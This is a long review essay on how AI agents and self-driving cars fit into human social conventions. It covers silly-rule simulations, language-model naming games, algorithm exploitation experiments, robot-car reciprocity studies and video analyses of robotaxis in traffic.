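When Oldenburg and Tan started a group with no norms, its members still converged on some, many of which served no purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that an agent would be mistaken to ignore such rules, even though ignoring them might seem efficient.

They define a *silly rule* as one whose observance gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Their example comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making arrows, smoke even the feathers, and use only dark ones. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The other men mocked the one man who used bright feathers, and he did not socialise with them. A robot that learned to make arrows by copying only the useful steps would break Awá norms. The wave of thanks on a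 narrow road may be a milder example of a silly rule, since it comes after both cars have got through.

In the model, 100 members of a group meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one member is the potential victim of a rule-breaker from outside the group and the other is a bystander. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do. The rule-breaker obeys if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the rule-breaker obeys and loses 1 otherwise. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Punishers lose a small amount of their score in every meeting to show that they are punishers.

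Leaving aside that cost, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members punish. Nobody knows the true share, so members estimate it from the bystanders they have seen, and can leave for good if it looks too low. Silly rules give them extra chances to observe bystanders without risking a loss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made members less certain about the share of punishers in their group. In a group where 60% were punishers, they replaced beliefs equivalent to about 50 past observations with beliefs equivalent to two. The average estimate was still 60%, but a single meeting with a non-punisher would now lower it to 40% instead of 59%. With nine meetings involving silly rules for every one involving an important rule, about 75% of groups survived for the length of the simulation, with 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members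 before they stabilised. When the true share of punishers dropped to 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

The benefit disappears if signalling lowers a punisher's payoff too much. A punisher who loses 0.02 per meeting loses 0.2 over ten meetings, which is all that a victim can expect to gain from one important meeting when 60% of agents punish. At that level of loss, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

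An agent that discards silly rules as noise thus loses evidence about whether people enforce the rules that matter. An agent still needs to know which rules are silly, so that it can drop those first when it can't follow them all and can expect dress codes to vary more between places than rules against speeding. The simulated groups contained no AI agents, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people to judge how well their norms are holding up, but leave the question open.

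### Conventions among language models

The agents described so far ran software built for one small simulated world. A language model has already learned a lot about human conventions from its training text, and it can adjust to a short record of recent encounters without retraining. Researchers have used these features to study how populations of agents form conventions.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five encounters, and the instructions never mentioned a wider population. Populations of each of the four models tested nevertheless agreed on a single letter, usually within 15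 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

When Llama 3.1 agents had a choice between Q and M, all 40 populations settled on M, even though the agents' first picks were almost evenly split. The preference appeared after a few encounters, so testing one agent on its first choice would not have revealed it. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, next chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

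Flint Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had settled on one of two letters and added committed agents that always used the other. The number of committed agents needed to overturn the convention varied widely.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed against the favoured letter | Committed agents needed against the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
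| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Because both letters earn the same reward, the adoption threshold from coordination theory would be 50%. Most of the thresholds here are lower, probably because an agent that remembers only its last few encounters (three for Llama 3 70B, five for the other models) can switch after a short run of meetings with committed agents. In a later experiment, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair of conventions where the threshold was 3% in one direction and over 63% in the other. A developer who relies on a convention to keep a group of agents safe therefore can't assume that one threshold applies to every challenge to it.

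Group size also affects which convention forms. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated populations using choice probabilities extracted from four models. Chance often decided which word small groups settled on, while large groups almost always settled on the same one. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more tended towards the other. A test with ten agents may therefore produce a different convention from the one ten thousand would form.

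Researchers dispute how much of this is real negotiation. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's instructions to 14 models and found that most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. The agents might therefore just be reproducing published results from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked described the game as having a single partner, and that agents following a memorised script would have kept the established letter instead of adopting a minority's choice. The second point is persuasive for the tipping results, but it doesn't settle how the conventions first formed.

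A replication partly supports both sides. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game on 12 small models, and conventions formed in ten of them, largely because copies of a model start out favouring the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, which suggests that the agents were now negotiating to some extent. A committed minority of 20% overturned the convention in two of the nine models tested. Two others needed 30%, three needed 40%, and in the last two 40% was not enough.

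Small changes in presentation could matter a lot. One model stopped forming conventions altogether when Bin Tareaf laid out the agents' character descriptions as a table instead of a sentence.

Bin Tareaf also tested whether models notice that a familiar game has changed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or gets nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player got 40 points for rejecting an offer. That player should then reject anything lower, but only one of the 12 models, the only one trained to reason at length, set its threshold at 40. Another accepted every offer, even 10 points. An agent that knows many human conventions can thus apply one where it no longer fits. However, all 12 models could run on a single consumer graphics card, and the strongest models of 2026 may do much better.

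### Simulated partners and real ones

The norms in these experiments are all simpler than those of a street or an office. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer chose from a list that included the right answers. Nobody has such a list for a real street, where even a flash of the headlights can mean more than one thing.

Using language models as the simulated partners doesn't make the partners behave like people. Bin Tareaf had groups of four agents decide how much to contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. In the first round, eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people do in laboratory experiments, but none did by the last round. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven of the models contributed more. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations "an emerging but still unreliable methodology".

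The difference matters most when people change their behaviour because of the agent, as pedestrians might once they know that a car will always stop. Hu and colleagues tested their agents with people, but each person played only one game with each agent. Hanabi's players also share a single score, so nobody could gain by taking advantage of a cooperative agent.

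## Laboratory experiments with people

Laboratory experiments replace simulated partners with people, who usually play for small sums of money. Researchers can pair a person with a machine to see whether people treat it as they would treat a person, or have a machine assist two human players to see whether the assistance changes how they treat each other.

### Favours that people don't return

If a driver pulls in to let you through on a narrow road, you probably feel you should do the same for her next time, but you may not feel this about a robotaxi. Karpus, Deroy and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which people played games with either another person or an AI agent. They used four classic *social dilemmas*, games in which a player's own interest can conflict with the pair's, and a game they designed called Reciprocity.

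The participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but they returned the agents' cooperation less. So doubt that a machine will cooperate doesn't explain why they cooperated less with it. This tendency to take advantage of a cooperative machine more than of a cooperative person is called *algorithm exploitation*.

Exploitation is easiest to tell apart from distrust when one player moves first. Suppose your partner gives you $5, the experimenter doubles it, and you then either send back half or keep all $10. You already have the money, so distrust of your partner can't be your reason for keeping it.

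The two problems also need different remedies. A robotaxi company could reduce distrust by showing people that its cars reliably give way. But the same demonstration might increase exploitation, because cutting in front of a car is safe only if you are sure it will yield.

People can treat a machine differently only if they know it is a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* describes a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which bots that passed as human were better at getting people to cooperate. Cooperation fell once the bots disclosed that they were bots. An agent that writes emails could hide that it is a machine, which a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat can hardly do.

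Algorithm exploitation also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared participants in Japan and the United States. The Americans took advantage of cooperative machines more than of cooperative people, but the Japanese participants did not. According to AlphaGalileo's *Philosophy*, a news release on the study, the researchers suggest that guilt explains the difference. People in Western countries felt remorse after exploiting a person but not a machine, while people in Japan felt equally guilty about both. Guilt is a plausible cause, although people who have just exploited a machine also have a motive to say that it didn't matter.

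An earlier experiment makes the contrast between the countries less clear. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found a bias against machines among both Japanese and American participants. Changing the ethnicity of the machine's virtual face could reduce this bias, but emotional expressions had a larger effect. People cooperated with a machine as much as with a person if it showed joy after mutual cooperation, but not if it appeared to be from another culture and showed joy after exploiting them. The Japanese result of 2025 may therefore depend partly on the machine's appearance and expressions.

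Jurgis Karpus, who led the 2025 study, conjectures that driverless taxis might become normal in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. Guilt is only one influence on how soon people adopt them, and exploitation of robotaxis has evidently not kept them out of American cities.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) uses "machine penalty" to mean how much less people cooperate with machines than with each other. Language-model agents overcame this penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. This gives developers a reason to avoid agents that always give way, even if they only want people to treat the agents well.

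### Cars that respond to the driver

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how contingent behaviour feels to the driver of the other car, compared with always or never yielding. Fifty people from New York City put on virtual-reality headsets and drove through intersections that had no traffic lights. The researchers had told them that they would meet self-driving cars. Each person had 12 encounters, one with each of three types of car at each of four layouts:

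- **The contingent car** slowed down and repeatedly checked whether it should go or wait. It made this decision with a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.
- **The yielding car** slowed down, then kept a low, constant speed until it reached the intersection.
- **The non-yielding car** drove through without waiting.

On five-point scales, drivers rated the contingent car 0.49 points less stressful than the yielding car and 0.78 points less stressful than the non-yielding one. They also felt more relaxed with it, by 0.55 and 0.90 points respectively. They were 0.39 points less hesitant than with the yielding car, but about as hesitant as with the non-yielding one, which makes its intentions obvious by not giving way.

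The yielding car crept forward instead of coming to a full stop well before the intersection, and several drivers couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. One called it "pushy aggressive". The experiment therefore counts against unclear yielding, but a car that made a full, early stop might have done better.

Yang and colleagues paid participants a flat $15, so participants gained nothing by pushing ahead of a cautious car. The results show which car people find comfortable but don't show which car they would exploit. Although the researchers recorded steering and braking, they based these findings only on what participants reported.

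In the interviews, participants described a convention that differs from the written rule. When two cars reach an uncontrolled intersection together, New York's driver's manual requires the driver on the left to yield to the driver on the right. Only four of the 50 participants mentioned this rule. Forty-six mentioned who had arrived first, and 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning. Most thought that a driver turning left should wait for one going straight, whichever side each came from. A car that followed the manual would sometimes go when the other driver expected to go first.

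A car trained on local traffic could learn drivers' bad manners along with their useful conventions, and someone has to decide which it should keep. Nearly everyone who reacted strongly against the non-yielding car also said it felt familiar, because they expected to meet such drivers in New York.

### Two people on a single-lane road

Machines can also change conventions between people. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied this with 150 pairs of people. Each person drove a robot car about six centimetres long from home, using a web browser and live video from a camera on the car.

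The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. A driver could earn up to $1.50 per round, and longer trips earned less. A driver who crashed or took more than 30 seconds earned nothing. Drivers could leave the road to let the other car pass, but this cut their speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds.

Some pairs drove manually, with only a warning when they got close to something. Others had automatic braking, which stopped the car once at a fixed distance from an obstacle, or automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment. A fourth group had both. In half the pairs, the drivers could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it.

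The payoffs form a chicken game. Let b be what a driver earns by going straight through and c the cost of swerving. The table uses b = 10 and c = 4 as an example.

| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 | b = 10 |
| You swerve | b − c = 6 | b − c = 6 |

If you expect the other driver to go straight, swerving gets you 6 instead of 0. If you expect her to swerve, going straight gets you 10 instead of 6. Over several rounds, a pair does best by taking turns going straight, which gives each driver 8 on average. This is a form of *reciprocity*, in which each driver returns the other's concession.

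Automatic steering replaces the 0 with b − c\*, where c\* is the payoff a driver loses to the delay when the car swerves by itself. With c\* = 3, each driver gets 7 when both go straight. Going straight is now better whatever the other driver does, since 7 and 10 are both more than 6. So both drivers go straight, both cars swerve at the last moment, and each driver gets 7 instead of the 8 they would have got by taking turns.

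Shirado and colleagues call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. In this example, the name fits only if cooperating means taking turns, because two drivers who both swerve get just 6. For the name to fit, c\* must also be more than half of c. If c\* were 1, both drivers would get 9 by going straight and lose nothing by giving up turn-taking.

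### Steering, braking and turn-taking

The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

To start taking turns, one driver has to give way early and slowly enough for the other to notice. The other then has to give way in the next round, which drivers were more likely to do if they had exchanged messages. Automatic steering interfered with both steps. Drivers sped towards each other and left the swerving to the car, so even when one did swerve early, the other often had no time to take advantage of it. Drivers with automatic steering sent at least one message only 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for manual drivers, and often passed each other before a message could appear.

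Shirado and colleagues also calculated from each car's path how much the driver had helped or held up the other driver. Driving was purely self-interested 13.6% of the time in the manual condition and 79.3% of the time with automatic steering.

However, drivers with automatic steering earned about 65 cents per round when messages were available, compared with 56 cents for manual drivers. They even earned more than the manual drivers who successfully took turns. An automatic swerve may have cost so little that there was no dilemma left. Automatic steering also reduced collisions, so it would be hard to object to if safety and speed were all that mattered.

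The pairs with both kinds of assistance help show whether money alone explains how often people took turns. Automatic braking slowed their cars so much that an automatic swerve cost more than a manual one, so taking turns again paid best, although a head-on crash was still impossible. Yet with messages available, these pairs took turns in 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for manual drivers. Shirado and colleagues think that people who can't crash stop seeing the road as a problem they share. The gap is the experiment's best evidence that assistance can weaken a convention even when the convention still pays. But each figure comes from only 15 pairs, and the percentages represent 8 and 37 rounds, so a few pairs that happened to start taking turns regularly could account for much of the difference.

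With automatic braking, by contrast, the share of rounds without messages in which just one driver gave way rose from 34.6% to 48.6%. Braking gave drivers time to see what the other was doing, but left the decision to them. Shirado and colleagues conclude that machines support reciprocity when they help people decide, but undermine it when they make the decision for them. One braking system and one steering system are a narrow basis for such a general rule. Automatic braking didn't significantly reduce crashes, and it made drivers arrive later.

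Another 30 pairs, all with messages, changed equipment after the fifth round. Drivers who gained automatic steering quickly stopped giving way. Drivers who lost it did not start giving way significantly more often, although a head-on crash was possible again. Shirado and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect on the convention. But these drivers had only five rounds to recover, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would last.

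Drivers' satisfaction with the other person depended on whether that person had given way, not on how much money the drivers had made. If people value courtesy for its own sake, counting only crashes and minutes will miss part of what they lose when steering is automatic.

The experiment never paired a driver who had assistance with one who didn't, though such pairs are common in mixed traffic. Their payoffs would be unequal. If only your car swerves by itself, the other driver can go straight without risking a head-on crash, and you lose time.

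### Real cars and virtual ones

Many traffic experiments use simulators, so it matters whether people behave the same way with virtual cars as with real ones. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared the robot cars with virtual copies in an experiment with 240 people in 120 pairs. Everyone drove through a browser and had nearly the same view. The main difference was that some people knew their car was physical.

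Without automatic steering, this had a large effect.

| | Virtual cars | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes with messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Turn-taking without messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Turn-taking with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

Drivers of real cars crashed less than drivers of virtual cars. They also took turns more when they could send messages. Without messages, they took turns less, possibly because they swerved later, which gave the other driver less time to respond. One participant who had taken turns wrote, "I am courteous in real life." With automatic steering, nobody took turns with either kind of car.

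The figures for real cars almost match those from 2023, and the two papers may share some sessions, so the follow-up may not be an independent replication. Its comparison with virtual cars is new and gives a reason for caution about simulator studies. If people crash twice as often when they know that a car is virtual, the New York drivers wearing headsets may also have reacted differently than they would on a street.

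### Programming a car instead of driving it

People can also act through a machine by deciding in advance how it should treat others. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found that people cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car than when they drove themselves. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers and a social dilemma on a computer, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

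The researchers had expected the opposite, Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, because earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to think that acting through a machine might make people more selfish. They think people were less selfish because the immediate reward for selfishness stands out less when you are writing a rule for later. You may resent losing three seconds to a particular driver, but still think your car should generally let people in. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) also found that delegating to machines made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

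These findings are compatible with the collapse of turn-taking. The volunteers who programmed a car still chose how it would treat others, but they chose in advance. Drivers with automatic steering still made decisions in the moment, but no longer risked a head-on crash if neither driver gave way. In the games about algorithm exploitation, the partner who lost out was a machine. The same person could program her own car to be considerate, drive aggressively in a car that swerves for her, and cut in front of someone else's robotaxi.

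However, robotaxi passengers usually ride in cars programmed by a company, which also has to consider trip times and competitors. Waymo, for example, has made its cars more assertive. The experiments suggest that owners might choose courteous rules for their own cars, but can't show what rules a company would choose.

### Deterring fast drivers

Careful drivers make the road safer for reckless ones too, so some people may drive faster if self-driving cars are very cautious. Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez (2019), in *Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars*, tested three ways to discourage this, with 326 people in groups of 8 to 12.

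In each round, participants chose to drive fast for £28, drive slowly for £14, or let the car drive for £7. An accident reduced the payment to nothing. Participants who let the car drive never had an accident, while the risk for those who drove themselves rose with the group's average speed. A fast driver had a 17.5% chance of an accident if all the others let their cars drive, but a 70% chance if they all drove fast.

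Under two of the policies, fast drivers had a 25% chance of paying a fine. The first set the fine at £4, and the second let each participant spend £1 to add £2.50 to the fine. The third policy changed only the wording, calling the group a "community" and describing the self-driving option as "safe".

None of the policies had much effect. Participants drove fast 46.7% of the time without any policy and 48.7% with the fixed fine. When they set the fine themselves, the share fell to 44.5%. People chose to contribute to the fine only about a tenth of the time, so in a group of ten it was typically about £2.50, less than the fixed one. If the small drop is real, disapproval from other drivers probably mattered more than the money. But letting participants set the fine also led some people to switch from self-driving cars to driving slowly, so average speed hardly changed.

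The later published version, Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez's *The effectiveness of prosocial policies*, adds that men and women reacted to the policies in opposite ways, which the averages had hidden. Without a policy, men and women drove at similar speeds. Under every policy, women drove fast less often than women without one, while men drove fast more often. The men may have been taking advantage of a road made safer by the women's choices. They may also have been following a norm, since they were more likely than the women to think that driving fast was normal in their group. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but under either one, a campaign for careful driving could benefit the people who ignore it.

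The game is a poor model of the harm from speeding, because an accident cost only that round's payment. Under the game's payoffs, a large group would have earned the most on average if about 55% of its members had driven fast and the rest had let their cars drive, which is more fast driving than the participants chose. The self-driving cars were also just an option on a screen, so nobody had to decide how to treat one.

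### How many people it takes to change a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention among people. Online groups of about 20 to 30 people played a naming game like the one for language models, except that they named a face in a photograph and played for money. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began to insist on another.

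These committed people got most of the others to switch from the old name only when they made up about a quarter of the group or more.

Participants earned the same for agreeing on either name, so coordination theory predicts a threshold of 50%. As with the language models, short memories probably explain why a smaller minority was enough. In Centola and colleagues' model, the threshold rises with the number of past encounters people remember.

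Robotaxis might not be able to change a convention on the road even if they made up a quarter of the traffic. Nobody cares much what a stranger's face is called, but drivers do care who goes first, and those who benefit from the old convention have a reason to keep it. The participants also couldn't tell who was working for the researchers, whereas drivers who can recognise a robotaxi can follow the new convention with robotaxis and keep the old one among themselves.

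### Stakes and strangers

A crash in the robot-car experiment cost a driver only that round's earnings, typically around 60 cents. With the payoffs of 10, 6 and 0 used earlier, going straight is the better choice if you think there is more than a 60% chance that the other driver will swerve. If a crash cost you 990 instead of paying 0, you would need to be more than 99.6% sure. Manual drivers crashed in about a tenth of rounds, so we can infer almost nothing from that rate about how often they would crash on a street.

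Comparisons between types of assistance depend less on the stakes, because automatic steering removes the penalty for a head-on crash however large that penalty is. Removing a larger penalty might even change behaviour more. But people might rely on automatic steering less readily if a failure could kill them. They might also be less willing to exploit algorithms in traffic, since stepping in front of a robotaxi is safe only if it has detected you, while keeping a machine's money carries no risk.

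The drivers also met the same partner ten times in a few minutes. On a street, drivers can seldom repay someone who let them in, and courtesy survives because people extend it to strangers. Shirado and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which drivers going straight let the first oncoming car turn left before them. Experiments with fixed pairs can't show whether automatic steering would weaken a custom like this, which depends on drivers across a whole city following it.

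Fixed pairs are more like office colleagues than strangers on a street, since colleagues deal with each other every week and remember who gave way last time. Two people who take turns accepting an inconvenient meeting time are in much the same position as the drivers. If software settles every clash for them, they may lose the habit of making concessions, though the driving experiments can't establish that. Colleagues also differ from passing drivers in that they can complain if they feel badly treated.

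## Video studies of self-driving cars in traffic

In experiments, researchers set in advance what each player can gain or lose. Nobody sets these stakes on a street, so some researchers film real encounters and study the recordings second by second, noting who moved, when, and what the other person did next. If a car slows and a pedestrian steps off the kerb, they conclude that she took the slowing as an offer to let her cross, even if the driver or the software slowed the car for another reason.

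The method comes largely from *conversation analysis*, a branch of sociology that studies talk by looking at how each speaker responds to the last. In traffic, researchers look at how road users respond to each other's movements.

People use their knowledge of how streets work to interpret a movement. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes a woman in California who takes a large step into the street behind a parked car. Software that treats her only as a moving object may register a possible conflict, whereas a person sees a driver walking round to her door while her passenger waits on the pavement.

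### Five elements of movement

For *Designing motion* (2023), Barry Brown, Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied video of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. They identified five basic elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown says road users combine these elements to make and accept offers, make requests, show urgency and display preferences.

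Suppose a driver wants to pull out of a side street into a slow queue. She asks to be let in by indicating and edging forward until her bonnet shows past the parked cars. A driver in the queue offers her a gap by holding back as the car ahead pulls away. She accepts by moving into it straight away. If she sits still for three seconds, he will probably assume she doesn't want the gap and close it.

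A human driver in a queue of traffic may leave a gap to let someone pull out of a side street. A self-driving car may leave the same gap only because its software keeps a long following distance. The driver in the side street mistakes the gap for an offer and starts to pull out.

A driver can vary each of the five elements, but the list doesn't specify what each one means. How large a gap must be to count as an offer presumably differs between a French village and an Indian city, so a car would still have to learn that locally.

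### Stops that look like invitations

Brown, Mathias Broth and Vinkhuyzen applied the method to self-driving cars in *The Halting Problem* (2023). They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while testing the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

In one video, a family of four stands by the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. It stops next to them instead and stays there for 11 seconds. The family then starts to cross just as the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology.

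The family's reactions make sense at every step. The slowing looked like an offer, which they declined with a wave. When the car stopped anyway, it looked as if the driver was insisting, and after 11 seconds they accepted. The software had probably made no offer. It may have stopped because people were standing close to the road, and set off again because they had stood still for so long, though the video doesn't show what the software was computing. Stopping is cautious as long as nobody responds to it, but this stop brought four people into the car's path.

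Four-way stops cause similar trouble. In the United States, the driver who reaches the intersection first generally goes first, but two drivers often arrive at nearly the same time and have to work out who goes by watching each other. Brown filmed self-driving cars at such intersections and, in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, describes how they stop and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they start just as another car does, and stop again.

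A delay of half a second could be enough to cause this. Suppose a human driver gives the self-driving car two seconds to take its turn and then goes herself. If the car needs two and a half seconds to decide, it starts moving just after she does. Both brake and the wait begins again, although neither was being aggressive. The car could avoid this by going sooner or by waiting until she has cleared the intersection.

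Brown mentions other stops with even more ordinary causes, such as a driver who was slow to enter a junction and a traffic cone slightly out of place. In the recordings, the cars most often responded to anything unusual by stopping. People usually clear up such misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance.

Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses for the same research project, points out that there is no "time-out mode" when people interact. People will take whatever a vehicle does next to mean something, even if it does nothing.

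A *minimal risk condition* is the state a self-driving system should reach when it can't continue the trip. During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymos appeared to stop in intersections and active traffic lanes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith cites these incidents as a reason to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

### How much 18 hours of footage can establish

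The recordings show how a misunderstanding develops, but not how often it happens. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, 18 hours of footage covers about 270 miles. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver by December 2025, according to a company figure that Bindley reports. A misunderstanding that occurred once every 100,000 miles would have happened 1,000 times over that distance, which could provide material for many YouTube videos.

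People also choose what to post, and they are probably less likely to post a video of a family crossing without incident. Brown and his colleagues relied on YouTube because companies keep their cars' performance secret. The footage dates from 2023 or earlier, so companies may since have fixed the faults it shows.

The group's later work depends less on what other people chose to post. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) followed two types of cleaning robot around a large European airport and recorded six hours of video during normal working hours. These robots also stopped suddenly, which made people nearby stop too, unsure whether to go or wait. The robots had trouble recognising who was walking with whom and what different parts of the airport were for. A person knows, for example, that waiting in front of a counter is different from waiting behind it.

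The airport study of cleaning robots makes it less likely that halting shows up in the videos only because YouTubers like to film it. But Brown and colleagues were looking for problems and did not try to measure the robots' performance, so their study doesn't show how often robots halt either. Cleaning robots are also weak evidence of how well current robotaxis drive.

Much of the recent footage of driverless robotaxis comes from bystanders. A video in InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* shows three Waymos stuck on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. Two had touched, and the third had pulled up facing them. None backed up or used its horn. The three robotaxis stuck in Austin came from different companies, but these all came from Waymo, so sharing an operator doesn't guarantee that cars can get unstuck. However, the contact between the first two may have triggered a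 separate collision procedure, in which case this was not simply a failure to negotiate.

Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, describes a Waymo that tried to get past patrol cars holding back traffic. The patrol cars were signalling largely through speed and position, as drivers do with each other. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall later that month, partly over closed freeway lanes.

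### People who test robotaxis

Some people deliberately test how robotaxis react. A clip in *美国男子伸脚、跳跃 反复逼停无人驾驶出租车* (2026), from the Chinese news site 深圳新闻网, shows a man in Austin sticking out his foot and jumping in front of a Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. The car braked hard several times and ended up in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on. This behavior is not new. *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* (Herger, 2026) reports that Kyle Vogt, who founded the robotaxi company Cruise, already had a series of videos of people jumping in front of self-driving cars.

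Crowds can stop several cars at once. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a night in San Francisco when people surrounded a Waymo and men climbed on top of it. At one point three Waymos were stalled, and police had to clear the crowd.

A car that waits for the road to clear can also leave its passenger stuck. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) interviewed a woman whose Waymo stopped at about 2 a.m. behind two drivers who were shouting and throwing things at each other. A human driver might have turned onto another street, but her car waited while she panicked.

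These incidents fit the prediction that people will step in front of a car they expect to stop. They are weaker evidence that people exploit robotaxis for gain, as players did with cooperative machines in the laboratory. The man who jumped around in the road in Austin, for example, saved no time by doing it. A better test would be whether ordinary pedestrians cross earlier, or drivers pull out more readily, in front of robotaxis than in front of human-driven cars. Either behavior would look like normal traffic, so bystanders have little reason to film it.

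Many people help the machines instead. Mlynar (2025) uses Pelikan's term "accommodation work" for the way people adjust their routines to fit new machines. Brown and colleagues cite a study from Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow. Such help makes a robot look more capable than it is to anyone who counts only completed deliveries.

### More assertive cars

Waymo's cars didn't always give way to pedestrians even before the company made them more assertive. In 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk (Ionescu 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). In his video, Fowler takes one step from the kerb and waits. Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and might not stop if the cars alongside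 don't. Fowler answered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk (Slashdot, *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*).

Both sides have a point. A pedestrian who takes one step and then stops looks much like one who is letting the car go first, and many human drivers would keep driving. But if Fowler is right about the law, the cars were following a convention that breaks a formal rule, to the pedestrian's disadvantage.

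By June 2025, Waymos had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, a habit that SFist (2025) called impatient and typical of human drivers. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it. He was "taken off guard" and correctly guessed that the company had changed the software.

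His surprise is understandable, because he had learned what to expect from Waymos when they were more cautious. A software update can change how a whole fleet drives at once, and pedestrians learn of the change when they encounter one of the cars.

Bindley also saw a Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. This avoids the long hesitation that Brown filmed, but makes whoever was next wait longer. The same car then changed lanes without signalling, which makes its movement harder to predict. Police in San Bruno pulled over another Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

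Passengers had reasons to like the change. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown because they weren't agile enough; one had left her stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now finds they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars very closely.

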